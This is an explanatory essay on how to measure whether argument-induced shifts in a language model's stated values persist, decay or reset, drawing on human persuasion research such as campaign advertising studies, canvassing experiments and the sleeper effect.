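# Whether Shifts in a Language Model's Stated Values Persist, Decay or Reset

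## What it means for a shift to persist, decay or reset

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, are computer programs that generate text in reply to text. When a user asks a model whether it is wrong to keep animals in zoos, it will usually take some position, and after a long argument it may take a different one. Researchers study whether the new position lasts when the conversation turns to other subjects, whether it weakens, and whether any of it carries over to the next conversation. Psychologists have long studied the same questions in people, and the terms "persistence" and "decay" come largely from their work. The terms need some care when applied to a model, because a conversation affects a model through a different mechanism.

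### How a chat model produces a reply

Every conversation with a given model starts from the same weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm runs the network on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The resulting weights determine how the model responds to any text it receives later.

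Developers change a model's weights while building it, but the weights usually stay fixed during inference, the stage when people use the finished model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) treats this as part of the boundary between a model and the product around it. The paper defines a model as its trained parameters (the weights and a few related numbers) and its architecture, the plan by which the parts connect. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, is an input to the model rather than part of it, as are any documents the chatbot looks up. Developers sometimes train a model further after release, but a user who argues with a chatbot for an afternoon does not change its weights.

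If a model's weights are fixed, its reply in the eleventh round of an argument can differ from its reply in the first only by chance or because its context is different. The context is everything the model receives when it produces a reply, including the conversation so far. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless by default, which means that the programmer sends the full conversation again with every request. In the eleventh round, the request therefore contains the ten earlier rounds as well as the latest message.

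The same guide says that programmers may write the model's earlier replies themselves. A programmer could insert a concession that the model never made, and the model would process it like any other turn. So a model's own previous statements reach it as text in the request, just as the user's arguments do.

Some services store the conversation for the programmer. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", but it also offers a stored conversation with a permanent identifier, which a programmer can resume in another session or on another device. The programmer then doesn't have to resend the text, but the model still has to process it, and OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input in a chain of linked replies.

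The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a single request can use, and OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", distinct from the model's training data, and gives sizes of up to one million tokens. A long enough conversation will still fill it. The software around the model may then replace the older turns with a summary (compaction), or a chat application may drop the oldest turns as new ones arrive. In either case, a user could scroll up and read an argument that the model no longer receives.

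Even when a conversation is well below the context limit, the model does not always receive all of it. Many models generate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic describes a setup in which its interface removes the reasoning from earlier turns but keeps the answers. OpenAI lets programmers retain earlier reasoning with models that support it. A model may therefore receive its concession from round six without the reasoning that preceded it.

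A fresh context is a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones, not even a summary. The model's weights still shape its responses, and the context may include a system prompt that the application supplies to every conversation. An application with a memory feature can place notes from past conversations before the user's first message, so a chat that looks empty may not be a fresh context.

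### Stated values as distributions of answers

A stated value is the position a model gives when someone asks it what is right, important or preferable. A probe is the question that elicits it. A single answer to a probe is weak evidence because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models can give inconsistent answers to identical input. This can happen because software typically picks each token at random from candidates that the model has scored.

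It makes sense to treat a stated value as a probability distribution over the answers a model might give to a probe. Here *x* is the probe, *y* is an answer and *c* is any text before the probe. The model's baseline is p(*y* | *x*, no context), the distribution of answers when the probe stands alone. After some conversation, the distribution becomes p(*y* | *x*, *c*). The shift is the change from the first distribution to the second. The weights and the wording of the probe are the same in both, and only *c* differs.

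Researchers estimate these distributions by asking repeatedly, and they usually ask in one of two forms.

A forced choice asks the model to pick one of two positions. In an example from *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026), the model must say whether it agrees with a statement about research into climate geoengineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, or with a statement that the risks of geoengineering are too great. Over many trials, the stated value is the percentage of answers that favour one side, and the shift is the change in that percentage. If a model picks the second statement in 10 of 100 trials at baseline and in 60 of 100 after an argument, the shift is 50 percentage points.

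The alternative is a scale. The model rates its agreement with a claim from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and the researcher averages the ratings. The shift is then the difference between two averages:

shift = average rating given *x* and *c* − average rating given *x* alone

Forced choices can miss a shift, because a model that moves from mild disagreement to near-neutrality may keep picking the same side every time. A rating scale can detect that movement, but a ten-point change does not necessarily mean the same thing at every part of the range. Averages also hide how the ratings are spread. An average of 50 can come from ten ratings of 50, or from five ratings of 30 and five of 70, in which case the model wavers between two positions.

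The probe can affect what it measures. Once a model has answered "65" and the answer stays in the conversation, every later request includes that number, and a later rating of 65 might reflect the earlier answer more than the argument. With a stateless interface, a researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation, adding the probe to the copy, recording the answer and discarding the copy. The original conversation then continues without the probe. The researcher can also probe a hundred copies to estimate the distribution of answers at a single point in the conversation. This isn't possible with a human subject, who may remember the question and can give only one answer at a time.

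These definitions concern a model's answers to questions and do not depend on what, if anything, it believes. Jeong and colleagues likewise state that their analysis does not assume that models form beliefs as humans do. A changed answer also does not show how a model will behave when it writes code or searches the web, which they treat as a separate question and measure separately.

### One invented example

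In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to rate the claim "It is wrong to keep animals in zoos" in ten new conversations. The ratings are 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 35 and 35, an average of 30. A user then argues for the claim for ten rounds, and the average rating rises to 65. After twenty more turns about recipes, train times and a spreadsheet, the average is 50. The researcher asks the same question in a new conversation, and the rating is 30. Finally, the researcher reopens the saved conversation where it left off and asks again, and the rating is 50.

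| Point of measurement | Text before the probe | Average rating | Shift | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | None | 30 | 0 | Baseline |
| After ten rounds of argument | The argument | 65 | +35 | Shift |
| After twenty unrelated turns | The argument, then the unrelated turns | 50 | +20 | Decay of 15 points; persistence of 20 |
| In a fresh context | None | 30 | 0 | Reset |
| Saved conversation reopened | The argument, then the unrelated turns | 50 | +20 | Persistence |

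Averages are needed because the baseline ratings vary. A single rating of 35 after some argument would not be evidence of a shift, since the model gives 35 in two of ten fresh contexts. An average of 65 is far outside the range of the baseline ratings.

The fall from 65 to 50 is decay, because the argument is still in the context word for word but now affects the answer less. A shift persists as long as a later probe can still measure it, so the remaining 20 points count as persistence. Because a shift can decay and persist at the same time, a useful report gives the fraction that survives, which here is 20 of the original 35 points, or 57 per cent.

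Psychologists often insert an unrelated task between a message and a later measurement, and filler turns serve a similar purpose in experiments on models. Jeong and colleagues probe a model's position before the persuasion, directly after it, and again after eight unrelated questions and answers, which they describe as a conversational delay. If the model starts at A, moves to B and still answers B at the end, they count the change as persisting. If it returns to A, the change faded, and if it never leaves A, there was no change. This works well for a forced choice, but it classes a change as either persisting or fading when decay may be a matter of degree. The invented model averages 50 after the filler turns, which is the midpoint of the scale. In a forced choice, it might well pick B in about half the trials and A in the rest, so the same partial decay would count as persistence in some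 trials and fading in others.

The filler turns could change the model's answer on their own. A researcher can check this by running the twenty unrelated turns without the argument before them. If the model then rates the claim at 35, the filler accounts for 5 of the 20 points between the baseline and the late rating, and the argument accounts for the other 15. Jeong and colleagues include this type of comparison in their experiments on later tasks, where some models receive a neutral exchange with the same number of turns instead of the persuasion.

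The return to 30 in the fresh context is a reset because the text that produced the shift is no longer there. Complete decay could produce the same rating, since a model could in principle drift all the way back to 30 while the argument was still in its context. In the example, the cause is clear because the researcher opened a new conversation. It is harder to identify when a chat application drops old turns to make room for new ones. If the ten rounds of argument had fallen out of the context window during the twenty unrelated turns, a fall in the rating would have been at least partly a reset, but anyone reading the transcript on a screen would have taken it for decay. To tell a reset from decay, a researcher has to know what text the request contained.

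The rating is 50 in the reopened conversation because the same weights receive the same text as before, which gives the same distribution of answers. The model did not go back to its old view and then get persuaded again. The fresh context was a different input, and it never removed the shift from the saved conversation. Carry-over is an influence from one session on the answers in a later one, as when a memory feature copies a note about zoos into a new chat. If the new conversation in the example had produced an average of 40 instead of 30, that would have been a reason to look for carry-over.

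### Why time means something different for a model

For a person, how long a shift lasts is measured in days or weeks. In that time, memories fade, other people offer other opinions, and new experiences bear on the question, even without further prompting. A psychologist who retests the same people after a month measures the combined result.

A model does no processing between requests. If the researcher in the invented example reopens the saved conversation after a minute or after a year, the request contains the same text, and the expected rating is 50 in both cases. The delay between persuasion and a later probe is therefore measured in turns or, more exactly, in tokens, since twenty one-line questions add much less text than twenty requests to summarise a long document. If a study reports that a shift lasted "twenty turns", readers can't tell how much text that was unless the study also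 gives the length of the turns.

Calendar time matters only through what people and software do with the text and the weights. If a developer replaces a model with a newer version, the baseline has to be measured again. Stored text may also expire. OpenAI keeps individual replies for 30 days by default, though replies in one of its stored conversations are exempt. A trial feature from Anthropic holds a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. But a programmer who kept a copy of the text could send it again the following year.

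## How long changed attitudes last in people

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes only within minutes of the message. Researchers who measured them again days or months later have found that anywhere from none to nearly all of the effect remained. Their methods for describing how much of an effect lasts also work for a model's answers.

### Measuring what remains

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which receives nothing or something unrelated. Both groups answer the same questions right after the message and again after a delay. The effect at each point is the treatment group's average answer minus the control group's. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average beforehand, so the message is the most likely cause of any later difference.

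The control group has to answer both times because opinions also change for reasons other than the treatment. Suppose the treatment group averages 60 on a 100-point scale after reading an article and 58 a month later, while something in the news moves the control group from 50 to 54. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 4, even though the treatment group's average dropped by only 2.

The persistence ratio is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect, here 4/10 or 0.4. The political scientist Alexander Coppock used it to compare 18 experiments in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017). Researchers had commonly judged whether an effect persisted by whether the later estimate was statistically significant. In one experiment Coppock reviews, a way of framing a bill raised support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and ten days later the effect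 was 0.41 points. Only about half the participants took the second survey, so the later estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or from 0.71. The significance test would classify this effect as not persisting, even though the estimated ratio is 0.58.

The ratio of the later effect to the immediate effect has weaknesses. When the immediate effect is close to zero, a small error in estimating it can make the ratio very large or negative. People also drop out between surveys, and those who stay may differ from those who leave, so Coppock computes both effects only among people who answered both surveys. A ratio of averages can also hide what happens to individuals. In Coppock's hypothetical example, half the participants change their attitudes at once and then change back, while the other half change only later. The average effect is the same in both surveys, so the ratio is 1,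 although nobody's change lasted from the first survey to the second.

### Fading to zero or to a floor

A ratio describes one delay. To predict the effect at other delays, researchers need a curve, and a common choice is exponential decay to a floor:

E(t) = F + (E0 − F)e^(−λt)

The effect of a message after *t* days can be written as E(t) = F + (E0 − F)e^(−λt), where E0 is the effect immediately after the message and F is the floor, the part that never fades. The rest, E0 − F, shrinks by a fixed proportion each day, set by λ (lambda), and has a half-life of about 0.69/λ days. The formula only allows effects to shrink, so it cannot describe a sleeper effect, in which a message that people had reason to distrust becomes more persuasive over time.

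The effect of 10 points falls to 4 points after 30 days. If the floor is 0, the effect falls to 40 per cent of its size every 30 days, so λ is about 0.031 per day and the half-life is 23 days. If the floor is 3, only 7 points can fade and 1 of them is left at day 30, so λ is about 0.065 per day and the half-life of the fading part is 11 days.

| Day | Effect with a floor of 0 | Effect with a floor of 3 |
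|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Both curves pass exactly through the two measurements, and so does a curve with any other floor between 0 and 4, because the formula has three unknowns and two measurements give only two equations. An experiment that stops at day 30 therefore cannot show whether an attitude is returning to its starting point or will keep part of the change permanently.

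A third measurement can separate the curves if it is precise enough. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points across people and each group has 300 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then extend about 3.2 points either side of the measured effect. An estimate of 0.6 points at day 90 would be compatible with a true effect of 3.0, so the researchers would still not know whether any of the change was permanent.

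### Television advertisements

The best-known evidence of fast decay comes from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, ran an experiment with the campaign using about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Most political advertising goes where a race is close, which makes its effect hard to separate from everything else happening there. To avoid this problem, the researchers randomly assigned when the advertisements began in each of 18 media markets (areas that share local stations) and how often they aired on television. The main television advertisement showed Texan landscapes and schools while Perry spoke of his pride in the state, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre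 J-PAL.

Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day during the campaign. According to a passage from the research quoted in Washington Monthly (2012), Perry's vote share rose by 4.73 percentage points per 1,000 gross rating points in the week the advertisements aired. At 1,000 gross rating points a week, the average household sees an advertisement about ten times. A week later, the effect of the same advertisements was −0.17 points. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits priming, in which a message brings a consideration to mind for a while without changing the underlying opinion.

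The Texas researchers grouped the advertising by week, so their results show that the effect was gone a week later but not how quickly it faded. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, looked at the decay day by day. They matched the advertising in each media market to about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign and 3,002 internet interviews from the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, with different people answering each day. The advertising was not randomly assigned, so they adjusted for party attachment, past voting, the week's news and other influences. As a check, they looked at the roughly 7 per cent of respondents in 2000 who watched no television news, and found that presidential advertising made no measurable difference to them.

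Hill and colleagues found that the effect of political advertising had a half-life of about four days in presidential races and one to two days in smaller races. In the presidential data, roughly five to ten per cent of an advertisement's initial effect survived for six weeks. In the smaller races, they found no sign of an effect beyond about five days, although few of those races had enough early advertising to reveal a small long-term effect. The initial effect was larger in the smaller races. A candidate who aired twice as many advertisements as the opponent gained about 2.5 points that day, compared with about half a point in a presidential race.

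The estimates depended heavily on the curve that Hill and colleagues fitted. The half-life of a presidential advertisement was 11 days with a plain exponential curve and 2 days with a power curve, which falls steeply and then flattens. The effect had fallen by 80 per cent by day 3 under one curve and by day 28 under another. Curves that fell steeply and then flattened fitted slightly better, and they agreed with a simpler analysis that compared blocks of days without assuming any curve. A half-life of four days is a reasonable summary of these data, but the estimate is very uncertain.

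A change in preference that lasts only a few days may still matter if an election falls within them. Hill and colleagues compared advertising with county voting returns in 2000 and found that an advertisement aired the day before the election had about 28 times the effect per viewing of one aired in the previous six weeks. People voted on opinions they would probably not have held two weeks later.

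### Conversations and newspaper articles

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested door-to-door conversations instead of a broadcast. In Miami, 56 canvassers talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. They asked voters to explain their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to see how that experience resembled the experience of transgender people, and finally asked whether the exercise had changed their minds.

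Because people who answer the door may differ from those who don't, Broockman and Kalla also sent canvassers to the control households, to talk about recycling. They then compared only people who had opened the door, 501 in all. The participants answered online surveys 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months later. The surveys included dozens of unrelated questions and appeared to come from a general opinion study, so people were less likely to give the answers they thought the canvassers wanted.

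The treatment group was more accepting of transgender people in all four surveys. The difference was about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for how warmly people feel towards a group. Broockman and Kalla also measured support for a local law against discrimination, on a scale from −3 to +3. The groups did not differ at first. From the six-week survey onwards, the question explained the word "transgender", and the treatment group was then 0.36 points more supportive.

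The researchers then showed everyone an attack advertisement of the kind that opponents of such laws had used elsewhere. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained between them. By the three-month survey, support had recovered from the advertisement, and the gap was still 0.30 points. The statistical evidence for both gaps is fairly weak, since each passes the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Still, one message had a lasting effect and another did not in the same people, which is hard to explain if attitudes in general are either stable or easily changed.

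The study did not measure attitudes immediately after the conversations. Its first survey was on day 3, by which time any part of the effect that faded as fast as a television advertisement's would mostly have vanished. The study therefore shows that a sizeable effect lasted from day 3 to three months, but a persistence ratio calculated from the first survey would probably be higher than one calculated from a measurement taken at the doorstep.

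Written arguments can also have lasting effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited about 3,570 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one of five opinion pieces, or nothing, and answered the same questions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on subjects such as a flat income tax and the government-run health service for veterans. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that employed most of the op-ed writers and paid the participants. Cato had agreed that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

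The immediate effects ranged from 0.43 to 0.92 points on seven-point scales. In Coppock's earlier analysis of the same experiment, 52.1 per cent of the effect remained after 10 days and 50.0 per cent after 30. This third measurement helps distinguish between the two curves above. If the effect had been fading towards zero at a steady proportional rate, only 14 per cent would have remained at day 30. A floor at about half the original effect fits far better. Coppock and colleagues had expected further decline and described the levelling-off as a "hockey stick". However, a slow decline over a year could look flat between days 10 and 30.

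The researchers took several precautions in case participants were merely remembering their earlier answers or had guessed what the survey was for. Half the participants did a distraction exercise before the second survey, which made little difference. Of the original participants, 84 per cent returned for the second survey and 69 per cent for the third, and the article they had read had no detectable effect on whether they returned. The researchers also ran the experiment on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals. The effects on this group were smaller but also remained measurable ten days later.

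An AI system can also produce a lasting change in people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average. According to the article, as quoted by Nieman Lab, the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", which is a persistence ratio of about 1. That is far higher than for the opinion pieces, but a personal exchange of evidence differs from an opinion piece in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which of them made the effect last longer.

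These figures come from the 2024 article, and its data have since changed. On 29 September 2026, a correction file appeared in the study's public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The record's abstract now gives 2,044 conspiracy believers in the main analyses. The two-month result is best treated as provisional until researchers have worked through the corrected data.

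### Why some effects last longer than others

The size of the initial effect is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Coppock compared the persistence ratio with the immediate effect across 60 treatment-control comparisons and found almost no relationship. In Hill and colleagues' data, the larger effects decayed faster, both in smaller electoral races and among less educated voters.

Coppock's explanation concerns the content of the message. He represents an answer to a survey question as a weighted sum of considerations:

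Y = w1·c1 + w2·c2 + …

Each *c* is a consideration, such as public safety or individual rights in the case of gun control, and each *w* is the weight the person gives it at that moment. A framing message changes the weights, while an informative message adds a new consideration. In Coppock's illustration, a frame raises one weight from 0.5 to 0.8, which later settles back to 0.6, leaving a third of the effect. New information enters with a weight of 0.3 and settles at 0.2, leaving two thirds. The illustration is based on the assumption that weights drift back more readily than people lose considerations, which the experiments test.

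Coppock sorted the 18 experiments by how much each message relied on information and predicted weak, moderate or strong persistence. After about ten days, 18 per cent of the effect remained in the weak group, 34 per cent in the moderate group and 58 per cent in the strong group. Across all 18 experiments, 44 per cent remained. Research reports on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93 per cent of their effect, while a gun control question worded to emphasise safety or rights kept none. The sorting involved judgement, and Coppock says he would now class two of the messages differently. He registered predictions for ten of the studies in advance, but for one of the others he already knew that the original effect had lasted ten days.

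#### Careful thought

Another explanation depends on when people form their opinions. Psychologists distinguish online processing, in which people form an opinion as they take in a message, from memory-based processing, in which they construct one only when somebody asks. In online processing, people keep a running tally of points for and against, and they can store the result and forget the details. In memory-based processing, they have no stored opinion, so their answer depends on whatever they can recall at the time. A message that a person has thought about carefully should therefore have longer-lasting effects than one that was merely fresh in the mind.

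Hill and colleagues interpret their advertising results this way. Most voters pay little attention to advertisements and a few think about them, which would explain why most of the effect disappeared quickly and a little remained. This is only an interpretation, because their survey data record how attitudes changed but not how people were thinking. An internet experiment they review, on attitudes to urban growth, supports it more directly. After 21 days the effect of strong arguments had mostly decayed, except in a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The canvassers in Miami tried to encourage this kind of thinking by asking voters to explain themselves, but Broockman and Kalla say they can't be certain that this was why the effect lasted.

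#### Memory

If memory-based processing is common, people who remember more of a message should stay changed for longer. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested this with "inoculation", which warns people about a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it before they encounter it. Their first experiment had 1,825 participants. The treatment group read an inoculation message about a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree about the human causes of global warming. The petition followed immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how much participants thought scientists agreed.

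The effect of reading the inoculation message was 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterward, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days, so the persistence ratios are about 0.52 and 0.38. Another group read the message again around day 8 as a "booster", and the effect in that group was 0.48 at day 29. The boosted group scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on a multiple-choice test about the message than the group that had read it once, but was no more motivated to resist misinformation than the other groups. Maertens and colleagues conclude from their five experiments that memory is the best predictor of how long the protection lasts and that motivation plays a minor part.

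The evidence that the booster itself increased resistance is weaker. The boosted group resisted the petition better than the control group, but its advantage of 0.19 standard deviations over people who had read the message once was not statistically significant. The booster improved memory considerably, so if memory were all that mattered, resistance should arguably have increased more. A second experiment used an online game instead of the text, and the game's effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 standard deviations in nine days. At day 29 there was no clear effect, even among people who had played a booster version.

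Other experiments suggest that an opinion can outlive the memory of its reasons. In one that Hill and colleagues describe, people read the positions of invented candidates and later judged them. Their judgements reflected all the positions they had read, not just those they could recall, as expected if people keep a running tally. In a later version that spread the positions over several weeks, the latest week's position dominated. The two lines of research also make different demands on memory. People can judge a candidate by remembering only their overall opinion, but they may need to remember what is wrong with a misleading petition.

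#### Repetition

Repetition can sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Hill and colleagues estimate that about half of the advertising effect surviving on election day in 2000 came from the final week's advertisements, and the other half from those of the previous five weeks. Each early advertisement had lost most of its effect, but there were so many that what remained added up. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers and commentators have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media decay after one exposure and accumulate over several. The paper sets out to examine both assumptions.

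An attitude change can look permanent when repeated exposure is maintaining it. If a television channel's viewers report the same opinions in surveys for years, those opinions may be stable, or the channel may be renewing them as fast as they fade. The two cases would look different only if the channel went off the air, because opinions that depended on it would then fade.

### Drifting back or updating

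These findings relate to a disagreement about what an attitude is. On the settled-dispositions model, adults have a fairly stable position on most questions, and their answers vary around it. A persuasive message shifts their answers temporarily, and they then return toward that position. On the active-updating model, people revise their position when they meet new information, and later changes start from the revised position. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared the two models in 2020.

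Researchers can test whether people have settled dispositions or actively update their attitudes without running an experiment, by surveying the same people three times. Suppose a woman rates a policy at 40 in one year and 60 two years later. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally noisy readings of the same position, and the best guess for her next answer is near 50. If she updates, the 60 has replaced the 40 and the best guess is 60. Across many people, researchers can check whether the first answer still helps to predict the third once they know the second, which it does only if dispositions are settled.

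If attitudes reflect settled dispositions, the gap between the treatment and control groups in an experiment should eventually fall to zero, because the treatment group returns to the position it would have held anyway. Active updating implies that the gap lasts until new information closes it, and how quickly that happens depends on how people combine new information with old. If they add each new consideration to a running total, later messages move both groups equally and a 10-point gap stays at 10 points. If they average, each later message pulls both groups towards the same position and the gap shrinks. For example, if everyone moves a tenth of the way towards each new message, 90 per cent of the gap remains after one message and 59 per cent after five.

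A shrinking gap does not by itself show that people are returning to a settled position, because active updating could also produce it. If people have settled dispositions, they should drift back to their own earlier position even if they hear nothing more on the subject. If they update actively by averaging, they should move only when they receive new messages, and towards whatever those messages recommend.

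The effect of the Texas advertisements was gone within a week, which fits settled dispositions well, although rival messages could also have removed it. The Miami conversations fit active updating better, at least for three months, while the attack advertisement in the same study behaved like a temporary push. The opinion pieces fit neither model exactly, since about half of the effect disappeared quickly and the other half stayed. Every reader may have kept half of the change, or half the readers may have changed their minds for good while the rest drifted back. The averages would look the same either way, and researchers can't measure each reader's effect separately because they can't observe the same person both with and without the article.

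## The sleeper effect and what it would take for a model to show one

The attitude changes described so far shrank or held steady over time, but psychologists have also reported changes that grew. In the sleeper effect, people receive a message together with a reason to distrust it (a discounting cue), and the message persuades them more weeks later than it did at first. Researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect, which seems to need special conditions. Their experiments are still a useful guide to testing models because they separate the influence of an argument from that of its source.

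### From a wartime film to a theory about memory

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues surveyed American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after they had watched an army film about the Battle of Britain, along with soldiers who had not seen it. The gap between viewers and non-viewers was larger after nine weeks than after five days, according to *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a review of the research. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, who published the result in 1949, suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source, and had later forgotten the source but remembered the content.

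The growth appeared on only some of the opinion questions. As Gillig and Greenwald (1974) point out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Hovland's team gave no rule for predicting which questions would show it. Opinions on some questions in a long survey will rise by chance, so a rise on a subset is weak evidence.

Hovland and Weiss followed up in 1951 with four articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines. They attributed the same article to a trustworthy source for some readers and an untrustworthy one for others, and measured opinions immediately and again later. The trustworthy sources persuaded more people at first, but their effect faded, while the effect of the untrustworthy sources held or rose slightly. Kumkale and Albarracín put the rise for each article between 0.13 and 0.32 standard deviations, none clearly different from zero.

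Readers could still name the untrustworthy source at the later test, which was evidence against the idea that they had forgotten it. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people still remember the source but it no longer comes to mind when they think about the topic.

If dissociation is right, reminding people of the source should bring the distrust back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some participants of the source just before the delayed measurement. Among people who received the message from a distrusted source, agreement rose by 0.11 standard deviations without the reminder and fell by 0.21 with it. The reminder also restored the gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources. The result fits dissociation, but either change alone could be due to chance.

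### Absolute and relative effects

In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received the message with the cue agree with it more at the later test than at first, and their agreement rises more than that of people who received no message. In a relative sleeper effect, the cue group's agreement falls less than that of a group that received the message from a trusted source or with no source named, but it does not rise relative to the no-message group.

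The invented ratings below, on a 100-point scale, show why researchers need both comparison groups. Each cell gives the average rating right after the message and six weeks later.

| Case | No message | Message alone | Message and cue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 40 | 60 → 52 | 42 → 50 | Absolute effect |
| B | 40 → 40 | 60 → 50 | 48 → 47 | Relative effect only |
| C | 40 → 48 | 60 → 58 | 42 → 50 | Relative effect only |
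| D | 40 → 40 | 60 → 52 | 30 → 38 | A backfire that wore off |

The cue group has the same ratings in cases A and C, but in C something else moved everyone's opinion by 8 points, and the message's own effect was 2 points at both tests. In D, the cue group also gains 8 points but never reaches the level of people who saw no message. The message and cue together moved people away from the message's position, which psychologists call a boomerang effect, and that reaction then faded.

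In case B the cue group shows no delayed effect. The relative effect comes almost entirely from the other group, which lost 10 of its initial 20 points. Gillig and Greenwald argued that earlier laboratory findings followed this pattern. No laboratory study they reviewed had reported a statistically significant rise in persuasion from a distrusted source, yet about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves presented the effect as established.

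### Failures and a narrow success

Gillig and Greenwald couldn't produce the sleeper effect, which they had planned to use as a starting point for other research. They ran seven experiments with 656 participants, using video messages that argued, for example, against routine medical check-ups. In some experiments the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In others, the researchers told participants that the content was not necessarily factual. After 10 to 14 days, agreement in these groups was essentially unchanged. The experiments had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

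One message, in favour of massive doses of vitamin C, gained support over time, but it had backfired at first, as in case D. The three experiments that also included a trusted source produced the relative pattern because agreement with the trusted source fell. A year earlier, Capon and Hulbert's *The Sleeper Effect* (1973) had similarly concluded from the existing literature that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions.

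In 1978, Gruder and colleagues reported two experiments that did produce a rise. They reasoned that the message's effect can emerge later only if the cue cancels it at the start. In one experiment, they varied what participants read after the message. The figures below are Kumkale and Albarracín's estimates, in standard deviations. The initial effect is the difference from people who read no message.

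| What followed the message | Initial effect | Later rise |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the conclusion was false | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| A statement meant to provoke resistance | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| A note that repeated the conclusion and called it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| The resistance statement and the note repeating the conclusion | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| The resistance statement and the note without the conclusion | 0.07 | 0.44 |

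When the cue barely weakened the message, agreement hardly rose later. When the cue cancelled it, agreement rose by about 0.4.

By then researchers had been adjusting their procedures for decades. Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986), in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, used the sleeper effect's history as an example of confirmation bias, in which researchers who expect a result revise the procedure until they get it and then generalise too far from that procedure.

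Two years later, the same four researchers published *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988), which reported 16 experiments on the conditions for the effect, including a replication of Gruder's. The effect appeared mostly when the cue came after the message. According to the textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, participants also had to note the important arguments and rate the source's trustworthiness right after receiving the cue. In the replication, agreement rose by 0.23 standard deviations after a short message and 0.30 after a long one, but fell by 0.08 when the cue came before the message.

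### The meta-analysis

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, with an average of 18 days between the message and the first delayed test. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who had a reason to trust the source and by 0.11 among people who received the message alone. It rose by 0.08 among those who received a discounting cue, but it rose just as much among people who received no message. Across all the studies there was therefore a relative sleeper effect but no absolute one, as in case C.

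An absolute effect appeared when the cue followed the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message, because the researchers repeated it or the topic was familiar or personally important. In these cases, agreement rose by about 0.25, significantly more than in the no-message groups. When the cue came first, changes ranged from −0.06 to 0.02.

These comparisons are across studies, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied the conditions at random. The studies that repeated messages also tended to use familiar and important topics, and many of them came from two research teams. The studies were small, with a median of 27 people in the cue group.

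Kumkale and Albarracín also found that the smaller the initial effect, the larger the later rise, as in Gruder's experiment. As they acknowledge, part of this relationship probably comes from how the two figures are calculated. Both use the score right after the message, so if that score is too low by chance, the initial effect looks too small and the later rise too large.

### Dissociation or faster decay

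Dissociation does not explain why the link to the source should weaken before the memory of the arguments. Pratkanis and his colleagues proposed an answer, differential decay. They treated the message and the cue as two influences that push in opposite directions and fade at different rates:

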